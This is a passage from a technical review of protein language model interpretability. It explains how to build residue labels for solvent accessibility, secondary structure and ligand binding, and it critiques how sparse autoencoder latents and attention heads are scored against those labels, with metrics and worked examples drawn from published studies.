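For a carbon atom with a radius of 1.7 ångström, the sphere has a radius of 3.1 ångström and an area of 121 square ångström. With 100 points per sphere, each point represents about 1.2 square ångström. A leucine whose carbon atoms have 25 exposed points in total therefore has an exposed area of about 30 square ångström.

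Large residues have more surface to expose, so researchers usually divide a residue's exposed area by the maximum for its amino-acid type. Tien and colleagues published a widely used set of maxima in 2013, based on models of each amino acid between two glycines. Their maximum for leucine is 201 square ångström, so a leucine with 30 square ångström exposed has a relative accessibility of 30/201, or 15%. It is buried at a 25% cutoff but exposed at a 5% cutoff. *BLAST-based structural annotation* uses a 20% cutoff.

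The choice of table for maximum accessibility can also change a label. Biopython, a common software library, uses an older table by default, which gives leucine a maximum of 164 square ångströms. A leucine with 35 square ångströms exposed has a relative accessibility of 17% with Tien and colleagues' maximum and 21% with the older one, so a 20% cutoff would label it buried in the first case and exposed in the second.

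Missing atoms can make solvent accessibility look too low or too high. A residue missing most of its side chain has little surface to count, so it looks buried, while residues beneath an unresolved loop look exposed. It is safest to label residues with missing atoms "unknown" and to check residues next to a gap separately.

### Lone chains and assemblies

As the section on choosing structures explained, a residue where two chains meet is exposed in the lone chain and buried in the assembly. Here are three invented leucines:

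| Leucine | Exposed area, lone chain | Exposed area, assembly | Label at a 25% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the core | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) | Buried in both |
| At the interface | 90 (45%) | 12 (6%) | Exposed, then buried |
| On the outer surface | 110 (55%) | 110 (55%) | Exposed in both |

Suppose a 200-residue chain has 90 residues buried in its core, 20 that are buried only in the assembly, and 90 on the outer surface. A latent is active on 75 of the core residues, 15 of those buried only in the assembly, and 10 of those on the surface. Its precision for burial is 0.75 if the labels are computed from the chain alone and 0.90 if they are computed from the assembly.

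It makes sense to measure solvent accessibility on the lone chain first, because the language model receives one sequence. A researcher can then check whether the latent separates exposed residues that lie at an interface from those that don't. This latent is active on 75% of the interface residues and 11% of the others, so it separates them well. The difference could still reflect amino-acid type, since interfaces tend to be more hydrophobic than the rest of the surface. Single-chain entries in AlphaFold DB can't be used for this test because they have no partner chain to define the interface, and their unreliable regions often look exposed.

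### When to keep accessibility continuous

Accessibility has no natural gap between buried and exposed, so a cutoff of 25%, for example, gives different labels to residues at 24% and 26%. Keeping the continuous value and using Spearman's rank correlation avoids this. Rank correlation suits quantities that vary over the whole chain, such as the output of a probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's vectors) or the total attention each residue receives from a head.

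Rank correlation is a poor fit for sparse latents, because most of their values are tied at zero. If a latent is active on a share p of residues, and ranks those perfectly as the most buried in the set, the largest correlation it can reach is

√( 1 − (1 − p)³ )

Setlur and colleagues report that latents in the smallest ESM-2 are active on about 1% of the residues in a protein. Even a perfect burial detector that is active on 1% of residues could reach a correlation of only 0.17. The limit is 0.38 for a detector active on 5% of residues and 0.94 for one active on 50%.

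A better measure for a sparse latent is the probability that a randomly chosen active residue is more buried than a randomly chosen inactive one. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and its chance level is 0.5 however few residues are active. Precision and recall still require a cutoff for counting a residue as buried, and repeating the test at 5% and 25% shows whether the result depends on that cutoff.

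### Labels that follow from amino-acid type

Both labels can be partly predicted from the amino acid alone. Leucine, isoleucine and valine tend to be buried, while lysine and glutamate tend to be exposed. Dividing a residue's accessible surface area by the maximum for its amino acid type corrects for size but doesn't remove these preferences.

Amino-acid identity helps predict secondary structure, partly because DSSP assigns labels from backbone hydrogen bonds. Proline has no N–H group, so it can't supply the hydrogen for one of these bonds. It is rare in the middle of a helix but fits well in the first turn, where the N–H groups have no partner within the helix. Glycine often occurs in turns. Valine and isoleucine favour strands, so a detector of those two amino acids could be mistaken for a strand latent in the first section's hairpin. A score for secondary structure or solvent accessibility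 therefore means little without an amino-acid baseline.

### Secondary structure across layers

Vig and colleagues measured how much attention each layer of TapeBert directs to residues of each secondary-structure category, averaged over the layer's heads. The share was fairly even across layers, while attention to contacts and binding sites was concentrated in deeper ones. An even share is weak evidence that attention tracks secondary structure, because heads that ignored it would also attend to helices in proportion to how common they are. The probes gave clearer evidence, recovering secondary structure from lower layers, before contacts and binding sites were fully available. Vig and colleagues concluded that attention captures more complex properties in deeper layers.

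Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, tested layers on a larger scale. They computed DSSP labels for SCOPe40, a varied set of protein domains, and fitted a logistic regression to the residue vectors of every layer. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always naming the most common class. These are some of the scores at each model's best layer:

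| Model | Three classes | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.635 | 0.516 |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.780 | 0.673 |
| ESMC, 600 million | 0.791 | 0.683 |
| ProtT5 | 0.787 | 0.678 |
| ProstT5 | 0.821 | 0.733 |
| ProGen2 Medium | 0.588 | 0.480 |

ProstT5's lead is weak evidence of what a model can learn from sequences alone, because its developers also trained it on structures written as strings of letters. ProGen2 Medium scores below the smallest ESM-2 despite having almost a hundred times as many parameters. It processes sequences only from left to right, so it computes its vector for the first residue of a helix without information from the rest of the helix. That probably explains part of the gap, although the models also differ in training data.

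Using eight classes instead of three lowers every score by about 0.1 but hardly changes which layers score highest. The layer-by-layer score curves for three and eight classes have a mean correlation of 0.996.

In most models, the scores rose steadily with depth and dropped slightly at the end. Joeres and colleagues therefore reject a fixed progression from simple to complex properties. They argue that late layers do best on tasks that resemble the training objective, which also concerns single residues. Their result is compatible with Vig and colleagues' probes if secondary structure becomes readable early and later layers refine it.

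The results of Whitfield, Marty and colleagues (2026) are harder to reconcile with this. They tested eight models from the ESM-2 and AMPLIFY families on 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins. According to the abstract on the website of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, early layers best captured physicochemical properties, the next layers secondary structure, and middle layers whole domains. Their labels differ from Joeres and colleagues' DSSP classes, and scoring both label sets on the same model would show whether this difference explains the discrepancy.

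### Latents more specific than "helix"

A probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not whether any single latent corresponds to it. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied individual latents by training sparse autoencoders on several layers of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. They also built InterProt, which displays each latent's values on protein sequences and structures. For secondary structure, they used TAPE's three-class labels.

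In most layers, a linear classifier fitted to the latents was more accurate than one fitted to the model's own vectors. Latents are computed from the vectors, so they can't contain more information. The higher accuracy means the autoencoder puts the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, though having more inputs may also help.

The latents with the most positive weights for "helix" were typically active only on helices. But Adams and colleagues found no generic helix latent. Some latents were active at the start of a helix, some only on buried helices, and some only on helices of a certain length. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, and only marginally on similar helices elsewhere.

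Such latents score poorly against a plain helix label. Suppose every helix has 12 residues and a latent is active on exactly the first four. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.33, so its F1 is 0.5. Against the label "first four residues of a helix", its F1 is 1. Combining DSSP with accessibility gives many such narrower labels, such as "helix and less than 20% exposed". A latent for the buried side of a helix would be active every three or four residues, so it would match "helix" and "buried" poorly on their own but could match the two combined. As with attention heads, researchers should choose the extra labels on one set of proteins and score them on another.

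Setlur and colleagues found similar subdivisions using Cα geometry instead of DSSP. Four latents shared a database label, a histidine kinase domain. In one protein, the first latent was active on the two ends of a helix-rich region, the second on its middle, the third on the segments connecting it to the next helix-rich region, and the fourth on that next region.

In layer 4, by contrast, the top latent for helix detected proline, and the top latent for disorder detected residues at the start of the chain. Adams and colleagues concluded that early layers lack general features for secondary structure and that the classifier relies on weak correlations there. The layer-4 classifier's score alone would not have shown this.

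### Burial in ESM-2 and ESMFold

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, compared ESM-2 with ESMFold's trunk, the network that turns ESM-2's vectors into a structure. They fitted a logistic regression to the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, then added latents from the trunk and measured the improvement in AUROC on other proteins.

| Label | ESM-2 alone | With trunk latents |
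|---|---|---|
| Residue is in a strand | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Two strands are parallel or antiparallel | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Two residues continue a β-ladder | 0.644 | 0.853 |

Adding shuffled latents changed scores by up to 0.010, so the trunk adds nothing measurable for either single-residue label, but it adds a lot for the pair labels. ESM-2 may still have information about which strands pair up despite the low ladder score, because this probe uses the two residues' vectors and ignores attention, which carried a strong contact signal in the previous section.

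Liu and colleagues also tested burial by comparing only residues of the same amino-acid type within the same protein. Trunk latents still reached an AUROC of 0.95, so amino-acid type can't be the whole explanation for those latents. This doesn't show the same for ESM-2, because ESMFold was trained on solved structures. The difference between 0.95 and 0.827 also doesn't show that the trunk is better at predicting burial, because the two tests sampled and averaged residues differently.

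Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a latent affects predicted exposure. They chose a hydrophobicity-correlated latent from the last layer of the same ESM-2 and changed its value while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin. The total accessible area rose by 31.5%, from 8,369.5 to 11,009.3 square ångström, and the backbone moved by a root mean square of 2.76 ångström. Exposure also rose when ESMFold received the original sequence, so changed amino acids can't fully explain the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one latent and one protein. A looser fold would also raise the total area. The change in each residue's relative accessibility would show whether buried residues became exposed.

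## Labelling binding pockets and scoring against them

A binding site is the group of residues that hold a ligand, which is another molecule such as a drug, a metal ion or the compound an enzyme acts on. A pocket is a binding site that forms a cavity. Labels for contacts, secondary structure and burial need only the protein's coordinates, but binding labels also need evidence about the ligand. That evidence doesn't exist for most proteins, so an unlabelled residue may still bind something.

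### Three sources of labels

The most direct source is a PDB entry that contains the ligand. BioLiP2, a database of protein–ligand interactions, extracts binding residues from such entries every week. Under the rule that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *BioLiP2*, two non-hydrogen atoms are in contact if

d ≤ r₁ + r₂ + 0.5

Here d is the distance between the atoms in ångström, and r₁ and r₂ are their van der Waals radii, a measure of atom size. For two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 ångström, the limit on d is 3.9 ångström. A residue counts as binding if it has at least two such contacts with the ligand. A ligand counts only if at least two residues of one chain bind it.

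Other distance rules give different labels. CASP's official definition uses the same formula but requires only one contact, according to *Protein ligand-specific binding residue predictions by an ensemble classifier*. *Benchmarking Zinc-Binding Site Predictors* selects residues within 3.8 ångström of a predicted zinc ion. The cutoff can matter a lot. For one enzyme domain, *DeepAden* combined ten ligand-bound structures and found 27 pocket residues at a cutoff of 6 ångström and 49 at 8.

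The second source is UniProt, whose entries list binding residues with evidence ranging from experiments on the protein itself to similarity to a related protein. According to *LIGYSIS-web*, only about 55,000 of UniProt's 248 million sequences have functional annotations for individual residues, and about 29,000 have a biologically relevant ligand in a PDB structure.

Pocket predictors don't need a ligand. fpocket fits spheres into the gaps between atoms and clusters the spheres to find clefts of a suitable size and shape. P2Rank scores points on the protein's surface with a classifier trained on known sites, then ranks the resulting pockets by their total score, as *Learnt representations of proteins can be used for accurate prediction* describes.

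| Source | What a positive means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a ligand | The residue touches a molecule in this structure | Sites that are empty in this structure |
| UniProt features | Someone has recorded the residue as binding | Proteins that nobody has studied; residues at the edge of a site |
| fpocket | The residue lines a cavity of suitable shape | Flat sites, and pockets that open only when a ligand binds |
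| P2Rank | The surface resembles known binding sites | Kinds of site that are rare in its training data |

A predicted pocket is weak evidence of binding. fpocket finds most known sites but also predicts many other pockets, and doesn't always rank the known sites first, according to *P2Rank*. *SiteFerret* reports that, for 57 known sites in 48 ligand-bound structures, fpocket's top-ranked pocket matched the known site in 68.4% of cases, and at least one of its top ten matched in 93.0%. Under a stricter rule requiring the ligand to cover at least half of the pocket, these figures fell to 50.9% and 73.7%. Labelling every residue in ten predicted pockets would therefore catch most real sites but add many false positives. Predicted pockets are more useful as a second check, to see whether a latent's unlabelled active residues at least lie in a plausible cavity.

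Ligands that sit between chains need extra care. BioLiP stores proteins as single chains, and *Q-BioLiP* reports that this loses some interactions in which a ligand touches several chains.

### Removing crystallisation additives

Experimenters add compounds such as glycerol and sulfate to purify proteins or grow crystals, and some of these molecules end up in the structure. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* points out that choosing the biological assembly doesn't remove them. A distance rule would label every residue near them as binding.

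BioLiP2 filters them in three steps:

1. Check whether the ligand is on a list of 463 compounds that are often additives. Ligands not on the list stay.
2. Discard a listed compound if it appears more than 15 times in the structure, or if its site consists of only two consecutive residues.
3. Search for any remaining listed compound in the title and abstract of the structure's main publication. Keep it if its name or a synonym appears there, and discard it otherwise.

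The third step keeps glycerol in the structure of an enzyme that acts on it. But the step can also keep an additive because the abstract mentions it, or remove a genuine phosphate ligand because the abstract leaves it out.

A fixed exclusion list is simpler, but it has to suit the question. *Fuzzle 2.0*, a database of protein fragments, removed 16 compounds on BioLiP's list, including glycerol, sulfate, phosphate and polyethylene glycol. It also removed calcium, which would turn real calcium sites into negatives in a test of metal-binding latents. One of the 16 codes is MSE, the selenomethionine discussed in the section on choosing structures. MSE is part of the protein chain, but a script that treats every non-standard residue as a ligand would label MSE's neighbours as a binding site.

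Deleting everything except the protein from a structure before running a pocket predictor avoids the problem. *Comparative evaluation of methods for the prediction of protein–ligand binding sites* did this before running eleven predictors.

### Unlabelled residues are often untested

A structure solved without its ligand has no distance-based binding labels, even if the protein binds that ligand in the cell. A protein with several binding sites may have only one occupied in the structure. Treating every unlabelled residue as a negative therefore counts correct activations at the unlabelled sites as errors.

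Suppose that 800 of 10,000 residues bind a ligand, and a latent is active on 500 residues, 400 of which are among them. If experiments have revealed a random 60% of the binding residues, the scores change as follows:

| | Complete labels | 60% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled residues | 800 | 480 |
| Base rate | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Active residues with a label | 400 | 240 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.48 |
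| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision divided by base rate | 10 | 10 |

If a fraction c of the true binding residues are labelled, and the missing labels are random, measured precision is c times the true precision. Recall and the ratio of precision to the base rate stay the same on average, so they are safer to report than precision alone.

Labels are missing more often for rare ligands than for ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, because experimenters have solved many structures with ATP and few with rare ligands. Two latents could each have a true precision of 0.80, one for ATP sites, of which 90% have labels, and the other for a rare ligand's sites, of which 20% do. Their measured precisions would be 0.72 and 0.16. Dividing by the base rate doesn't correct this, because the base rate is the same for both latents. A latent's rank would therefore depend partly on how often people have crystallised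 its ligand.

Some datasets leave out sites by design. sc-PDB, a popular training set, records only the most relevant ligand in each entry and ignores ions. *Seq2Pocket* therefore extended it with sites from AHoJ-DB, which covers the whole PDB. In LIGYSIS, a set of binding sites that includes ions, about 20% of the pockets bind them. If LIGYSIS left those pockets out, a perfect detector would be scored as wrong on about one pocket in five.

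A researcher can treat doubtful residues as unknown instead of negative. For example, an unlabelled residue could count as negative only if it lies outside every pocket that fpocket predicts. This avoids penalising a latent for activating on a binding site that nobody has tested, but it also removes the hardest negatives, so the score should appear next to one calculated with them included.

### Pooling sites over related structures

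Combining several structures of one protein fills many of the gaps. In this invented example, a latent is active on 20 residues, of which ten are in an ATP site, six are in a second site and four are in neither:

| Labels taken from | Active residues with a label | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Structure without a ligand | 0 | 0 |
| Structure with ATP | 10 | 0.50 |
| Structure with an inhibitor in the second site | 6 | 0.30 |
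| All three combined | 16 | 0.80 |

The combined label marks a residue as binding if it binds in any structure. A majority vote, discussed for contacts in the section on choosing structures, would be wrong here because two structures with an empty pocket would outvote one with a ligand. An empty pocket is not evidence against binding.

LIGYSIS pools in this way, using UniProt numbering to map the sites from different structures onto one representative. *Systematic domain-based aggregation of protein structures* pools more widely, combining BioLiP's labels over all proteins that share a domain, starting from 91,063 structures. This labels proteins whose structures nobody has solved with a ligand, but it assumes that relatives bind in the same place. *Turbocharging protein binding site prediction with geometric attention* checks whether the binding site is preserved in the related chain before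 copying the labels.

Pooling labels across structures makes heavily studied proteins appear to bind more, because each new structure can add positive labels but cannot remove them. It is therefore sensible to compare a latent's scores on proteins with many structures and on proteins with few. Pooling across a whole family also favours latents that recognise the family, since all its members receive similar labels.

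### Adding ligands to predicted structures

AlphaFold DB models contain no ligands, so a distance rule cannot label their binding residues. The haemoglobin model, for example, lacks haem, the group that binds oxygen. AlphaFill, an algorithm by Hekkelman, de Vries and colleagues (2022), copies ligands into these models from experimental structures of similar proteins. According to *Structural Bioinformatics and Deep Learning of Metalloproteins*, it finds similar proteins with a bound cofactor, aligns the residues around that cofactor with the matching part of the model, and places the cofactor there. It excludes crystallisation agents.

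Hekkelman and colleagues report 12,029,789 transplants into 995,411 models, or about 12 per model. Many of these will be the same site copied from different relatives, so they aren't independent evidence. A transplanted label is correct only if the protein still binds the ligand its relative binds. The label also depends on sequence similarity, which a language model also learns from. A latent that activates on the whole protein family would therefore match the labels even where the protein has lost the site.

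AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 can instead predict a protein and its ligand together, which doesn't require a related structure with the ligand already bound. But the researcher has to choose the ligand, and the predictor will place it somewhere even if the protein doesn't bind it. The resulting labels therefore depend on both the choice and the position being right. Pocket predictors can take AlphaFold models as ordinary input, and P2Rank has a separate configuration for them.

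### Attention to binding sites

Vig and colleagues scored binding sites with the formula they used for contacts, except that f(i, j) is 1 if residue j is in a binding site. The score is the share of a head's strong attention that goes to binding residues. They took the labels from the PDB and dropped proteins without annotations, which left 5,734 of 8,678 training proteins. This keeps residues in unannotated proteins from counting as negatives, but any binding residues that were not annotated in the remaining proteins still do.

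Binding residues make up 4.8% of positions in these proteins.

| Model | Binding-site share, best head | Binding-site share, average head |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | Over 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | 15.1% | 6.2% |

In ProtAlbert, 22 of 768 heads place over 50% of their strong attention on binding sites. ProtAlbert uses the same parameters in all 12 of its layers, so these heads are not 22 independent findings and could come from as few as two sets of head parameters.

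Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites attract attention because evolution conserves them, so they help the model identify the kind of protein. That is plausible, and it would explain why even the average TapeBert head scores almost three times the base rate. But certain amino acids are also more common in binding sites, and a head that attends to those would score above the base rate without any information about binding.

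TapeBert's head 11-6 (layer 11, head 6) places 49% of its strong attention on binding sites, or 48.2% according to another passage of the same paper. It places 64% on residues with post-translational modifications, which are chemical changes that the cell makes to a finished protein. These residues make up 0.8% of positions, so the head scores 80 times the base rate. But according to a table in the paper's appendix, the same head places 83.2% of its attention on cysteine, which makes up 1.3% of residues.

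### What a cysteine detector would score

Cysteine often binds metal ions such as zinc, and pairs of cysteines form disulfide bonds, which hold parts of a protein together. Suppose a head attends only to cysteines and chooses among them without regard to binding. If a share r of cysteines have a binding label, the head's score is simply r. A head that places 83.2% of its attention on cysteine, and the rest on random residues, would score about

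0.832 r + 0.168 × 0.048

| Share of cysteines with a binding label | Head that attends only to cysteine | Head with 83.2% on cysteine |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (the base rate) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 58% | 58% | 49% |
| 75% | 75% | 63% |

Attention to cysteine would therefore be enough to explain head 11-6's binding score if about 58% of the cysteines it attends to have a binding label. The figure is approximate because Vig and colleagues measured attention to cysteine and to binding sites on different sets of proteins.

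For modified residues, the same calculation with a base rate of 0.8% requires 77% of the cysteines to be labelled as modified. That can't hold for cysteines in general, because they are 1.3% of residues, and 77% of them would be 1.0% of all residues, more than the 0.8% that are modified. Either the head attends more to modified cysteines than to unmodified ones, or it attends mostly to proteins in which modified cysteines are unusually common.

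Some evidence supports the second explanation. As a null model, Vig and colleagues shuffled the attention weights from each residue, moving each weight to a random position in the same protein. Head 11-6 still placed 9.3% of its attention on cysteine, seven times cysteine's overall share. Random positions could score that high only if the head's attention is concentrated in cysteine-rich proteins. Such proteins often have many disulfide bonds or zinc sites. If the PDB annotations count disulfide bonds as modifications, that alone could explain much of the 64%.

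Neither of Vig and colleagues' checks distinguishes attention to function from these explanations. Comparing the score with 4.8% ignores amino-acid type, and shuffling the weights removes a preference for cysteine along with any preference for binding sites. A direct test would compare labelled and unlabelled cysteines within the same protein. If head 11-6 attends equally to both, it is detecting cysteines rather than binding sites.

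Heads that favour particular amino acids are common. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, TapeBert has a head that places over a quarter of its attention on that amino acid. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied the heads that protein language models use to complete repeated sequences, and found a cluster of 43 that favour subsets of amino acids. These heads were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so a head's depth does not show that it responds to something more complex than amino-acid type.

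### Latents for metal ions and other ligands

In *ProtSAE* (2025), Liu, Lei and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with binding labels as part of the objective. They assigned some latents to named concepts and added a classification loss, which pushes each of these latents to be active where its concept has a label. The remaining latents learned without labels. For metal ions, they used ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters and an existing dataset that covers zinc, calcium, magnesium and manganese. These are its test sets:

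| Ion | Proteins | Binding residues | Other residues | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 211 | 1,039 | 54,981 | 1.9% |
| Calcium | 183 | 1,034 | 65,820 | 1.5% |
| Magnesium | 235 | 893 | 87,913 | 1.0% |
| Manganese | 57 | 225 | 20,194 | 1.1% |

Liu, Lei and colleagues present the metal sites as case studies, with pictures of proteins in which the latent is strongly active at the true sites and mostly inactive elsewhere. Pictures are weak evidence when binding residues are this rare. A latent that was active on 90% of the zinc-binding residues and 2% of the others would look convincing in most pictures, but it would be active on about 935 binding residues and 1,100 others, so its precision would be 0.46.

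Because these latents were trained on binding labels, a good match shows that ESM-2's vectors contain the binding information, as a probe would. It doesn't show that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would learn a metal-binding latent without labels. The labels may also be incomplete, because manganese often replaces magnesium in crystals and a site recorded for one ion may count as a negative for the other.

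Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested latents that had learned without labels. They scored them against Swiss-Prot's curated annotations and compared only residues of the amino-acid types named in each latent's description:

| Latent's description | Compared among | Precision | Ratio to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc coordination, latent 1553 | Histidine and cysteine | 0.70 | 13.0 |
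| Zinc coordination, latent 1854 | Histidine and cysteine | 0.58 | 10.8 |
| Zinc coordination, latent 833 | Histidine and cysteine | 0.48 | 8.9 |
| Zinc coordination, latent 329 | Histidine and cysteine | 0.33 | 6.2 |
| Binding or active site, latent 1499 | Lysine and arginine | 0.17 | 20.3 |

Against all residues, the four zinc latents would have scored 23 to 79 times the base rate. Much of that comes from their activity on histidine and cysteine, but a ratio of 6 to 13 remains after controlling for amino-acid type. The remaining ratio is good evidence that these latents follow zinc sites rather than cysteine alone. Head 11-6 lacks this kind of comparison. The latents' measured precision is probably too low, because Swiss-Prot doesn't record every zinc site.

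The last row shows why both numbers are needed. Latent 1499 has the highest ratio, but only 17% of its active lysines and arginines have a binding or active-site label. The rest could be untested sites or errors, and the annotations can't distinguish the two. Checking those residues against pooled ligand contacts from BioLiP2 would resolve some cases.

Boltz-1 learned from solved structures, so these results don't show that a model trained only on sequences has similar latents. A sparse autoencoder for ESMC, a more recent protein language model with 6 billion parameters, has 16,384 latents, and GPT-5 wrote a description of each. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,984 of the descriptions concern ligand-binding sites. Those descriptions are hypotheses, and scoring the 2,984 latents against bound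 ligands, one amino-acid type at a time, would show how many of them activate at binding sites.

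## Scoring sparse autoencoder latents against residue labels

A latent has one value per residue, so researchers can compare it directly with labels for secondary structure, burial or binding. But a dictionary of 10,240 latents and a list of 433 labels give 4.4 million pairs, and some of these will match well by chance.

### From activations to a score

The procedure that Simon and Zou used for InterPLM, and that Parsan and colleagues later adopted, has five steps:

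1. Divide each latent's values by the largest value it reaches on a big sample of proteins, so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a threshold and count the latent as active wherever its value is higher. Simon and Zou tried 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. Compute precision, recall and F1 for every latent and label, and keep the threshold with the highest F1.
4. For each label, pick the latent with the highest F1.
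5. Score that latent again on proteins that played no part in the choice.

Normalising lets the same thresholds apply to every latent, but the scale depends on the single residue where the latent is most active. If a latent reaches 20 in one unusual protein and no more than 5 elsewhere, its normalised values in all the other proteins are at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, it then counts as active only in the unusual protein. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of the latent's non-zero values, so about a fifth of those values always count as active.

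For the last step, Simon and Zou drew 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins at random, chose latents on one half and scored them on the other. The threshold chosen on the first half should also stay fixed, because picking the best of five thresholds on the second half would raise the score again. Simon and Zou don't mention clustering the proteins by sequence identity before splitting them, so scoring on the second half reduces the risk of chance matches but doesn't test whether a latent works on protein families absent from the first half.

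Which latent ranks first also depends on the score. Liu and colleagues chose latents from ESMFold's trunk in two ways, by maximising AUROC over all residues and by maximising AUROC among residues of the same amino-acid type in the same protein.

| Label | Latent chosen by | AUROC, all residues | AUROC, same amino-acid type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation (attached sugar) | All residues | 0.950 | 0.563 |
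| Glycosylation (attached sugar) | Same type | 0.691 | 0.782 |
| Active site | All residues | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Active site | Same type | 0.581 | 0.974 |
| Signal peptide | Either | 0.881 | 0.965 |

The latent that scores highest for glycosylation over all residues is close to an asparagine detector. It barely separates the asparagines that carry a sugar from those that don't. The same dictionary contained a better latent, but ranking over all residues didn't place it first.

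The highest-scoring latent can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Jedryszek and Crook therefore search each retrained dictionary for up to eight latents that activate on the same residues as the original one, and consider their decoder directions together in case the original latent has split into several.

### The F1 of a latent that is always active

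Suppose a share p of all residues have the label. A latent that is active everywhere has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 · p · 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

| Base rate p | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 if always active | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Simon and Zou count a latent as matching a label if its F1 exceeds 0.5. A latent that is active on every residue has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of residues with the label, so it passes this cutoff whenever p exceeds one third. Metal-binding residues are far too rare for that, but helical residues can make up more than a third of a set of solved structures, and so can residues counted as buried at a 25% accessibility cutoff.

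Few latents are active on every residue, but the F1 formula also affects the choice of threshold. A latent that is active on a random share a of residues has a precision equal to the label's prevalence p and a recall of a, so its F1 is 2pa/(p + a), which rises with a. A lower threshold increases a, so for a common label the search over thresholds will favour the lowest one for any latent that carries little information.

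One remedy is to rescale the score so that an always-active latent gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

(F1 − F₀) / (1 − F₀), with F₀ = 2p / (1 + p)

The strand latent in the first section's hairpin had an F1 of 0.8 at a base rate of 0.6. F₀ is 0.75 at that base rate, so the latent's rescaled score is only 0.2.

### InterPLM's matches

Simon and Zou trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 and scored the latents against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They kept only concepts with more than 10 separate domains or more than 1,500 residues in the half used for choosing. They also scored the model's neurons, the single entries of its vectors. *Nature Methods* published the paper in 2025. These are the preprint's highest figures for any layer:

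| | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a layer | 10,240 | 320 |
| Units that match a concept | 2,548 | 46 |
| Share of units | 25% | 14% |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

The gap between 2,548 and 46 is partly due to the size of the dictionary. As a share of all units, latents match less than twice as often as neurons. The number of distinct concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder separates information that neurons mix, although more units also mean more chances of a match. Size alone can't explain the result, because latents from an equally large dictionary trained on shuffled ESM-2 weights matched no concept. The comparison puts neurons at some disadvantage, because Simon and Zou scaled each neuron from its minimum to its maximum and counted only high values as active. A neuron that marks a concept with low values would therefore not match it.

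Few of the matches concern structure in the sense used in earlier sections. Simon and Zou tested Swiss-Prot's helix, strand and turn annotations, but none of the three appears in their list of matched concepts, which consists mostly of named domains, along with disulfide bonds, coiled coils and signal peptides. The labels could be the cause, because UniProt records helices and strands only for proteins with a solved structure, and most Swiss-Prot proteins don't have one. If one protein in ten did, a perfect helix detector would have a precision of about 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The missing matches are therefore not evidence that ESM-2 lacks helix latents. Using DSSP labels on solved structures avoids this problem, but it raises the base rate enough that an always-active latent may pass.

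Missing annotations also lower the scores of more specific latents. Latent 939 in layer 4 is active on one conserved residue of the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. Only one of the proteins where it was highly active had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked whether BLAST, the standard search for similar sequences, would have found the same missing label. If so, the latent is still a valid detector, but it adds little to existing annotation methods.

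### Recall per domain

Many latents mark a small part of a much larger annotated region. Simon and Zou's example is latent 7653, which is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set had 45 of these domains, and every active residue lay inside one, so precision was 1. But two residues are a tiny part of a domain of roughly 180, so recall was 0.011. The F1 is

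2 · 1 · 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall per domain, but still calculate precision per residue. A domain counts as found if the latent is active on at least one of its residues. Latent 7653 is active in all 45 domains, so its recall and F1 are both 1.

This fixes a fault, because a latent that marks the same two positions in every recombinase and nothing else is clearly related to recombinases. But the new score no longer depends on how much of the domain the latent covers. A latent active on all 180 residues would also score 1, so a latent that "matches the domain" could mark two of its residues or all of them.

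Recall per domain also helps latents that are active at random. If a latent is active on a random share a of residues, it hits at least one residue of a segment of length n with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Here are the scores of a latent active on a random 2% of residues, for a label that covers 40% of all residues:

| Length of each labelled segment | Recall per residue | F1 | Recall per segment | F1 |
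|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 residues | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 200 residues | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

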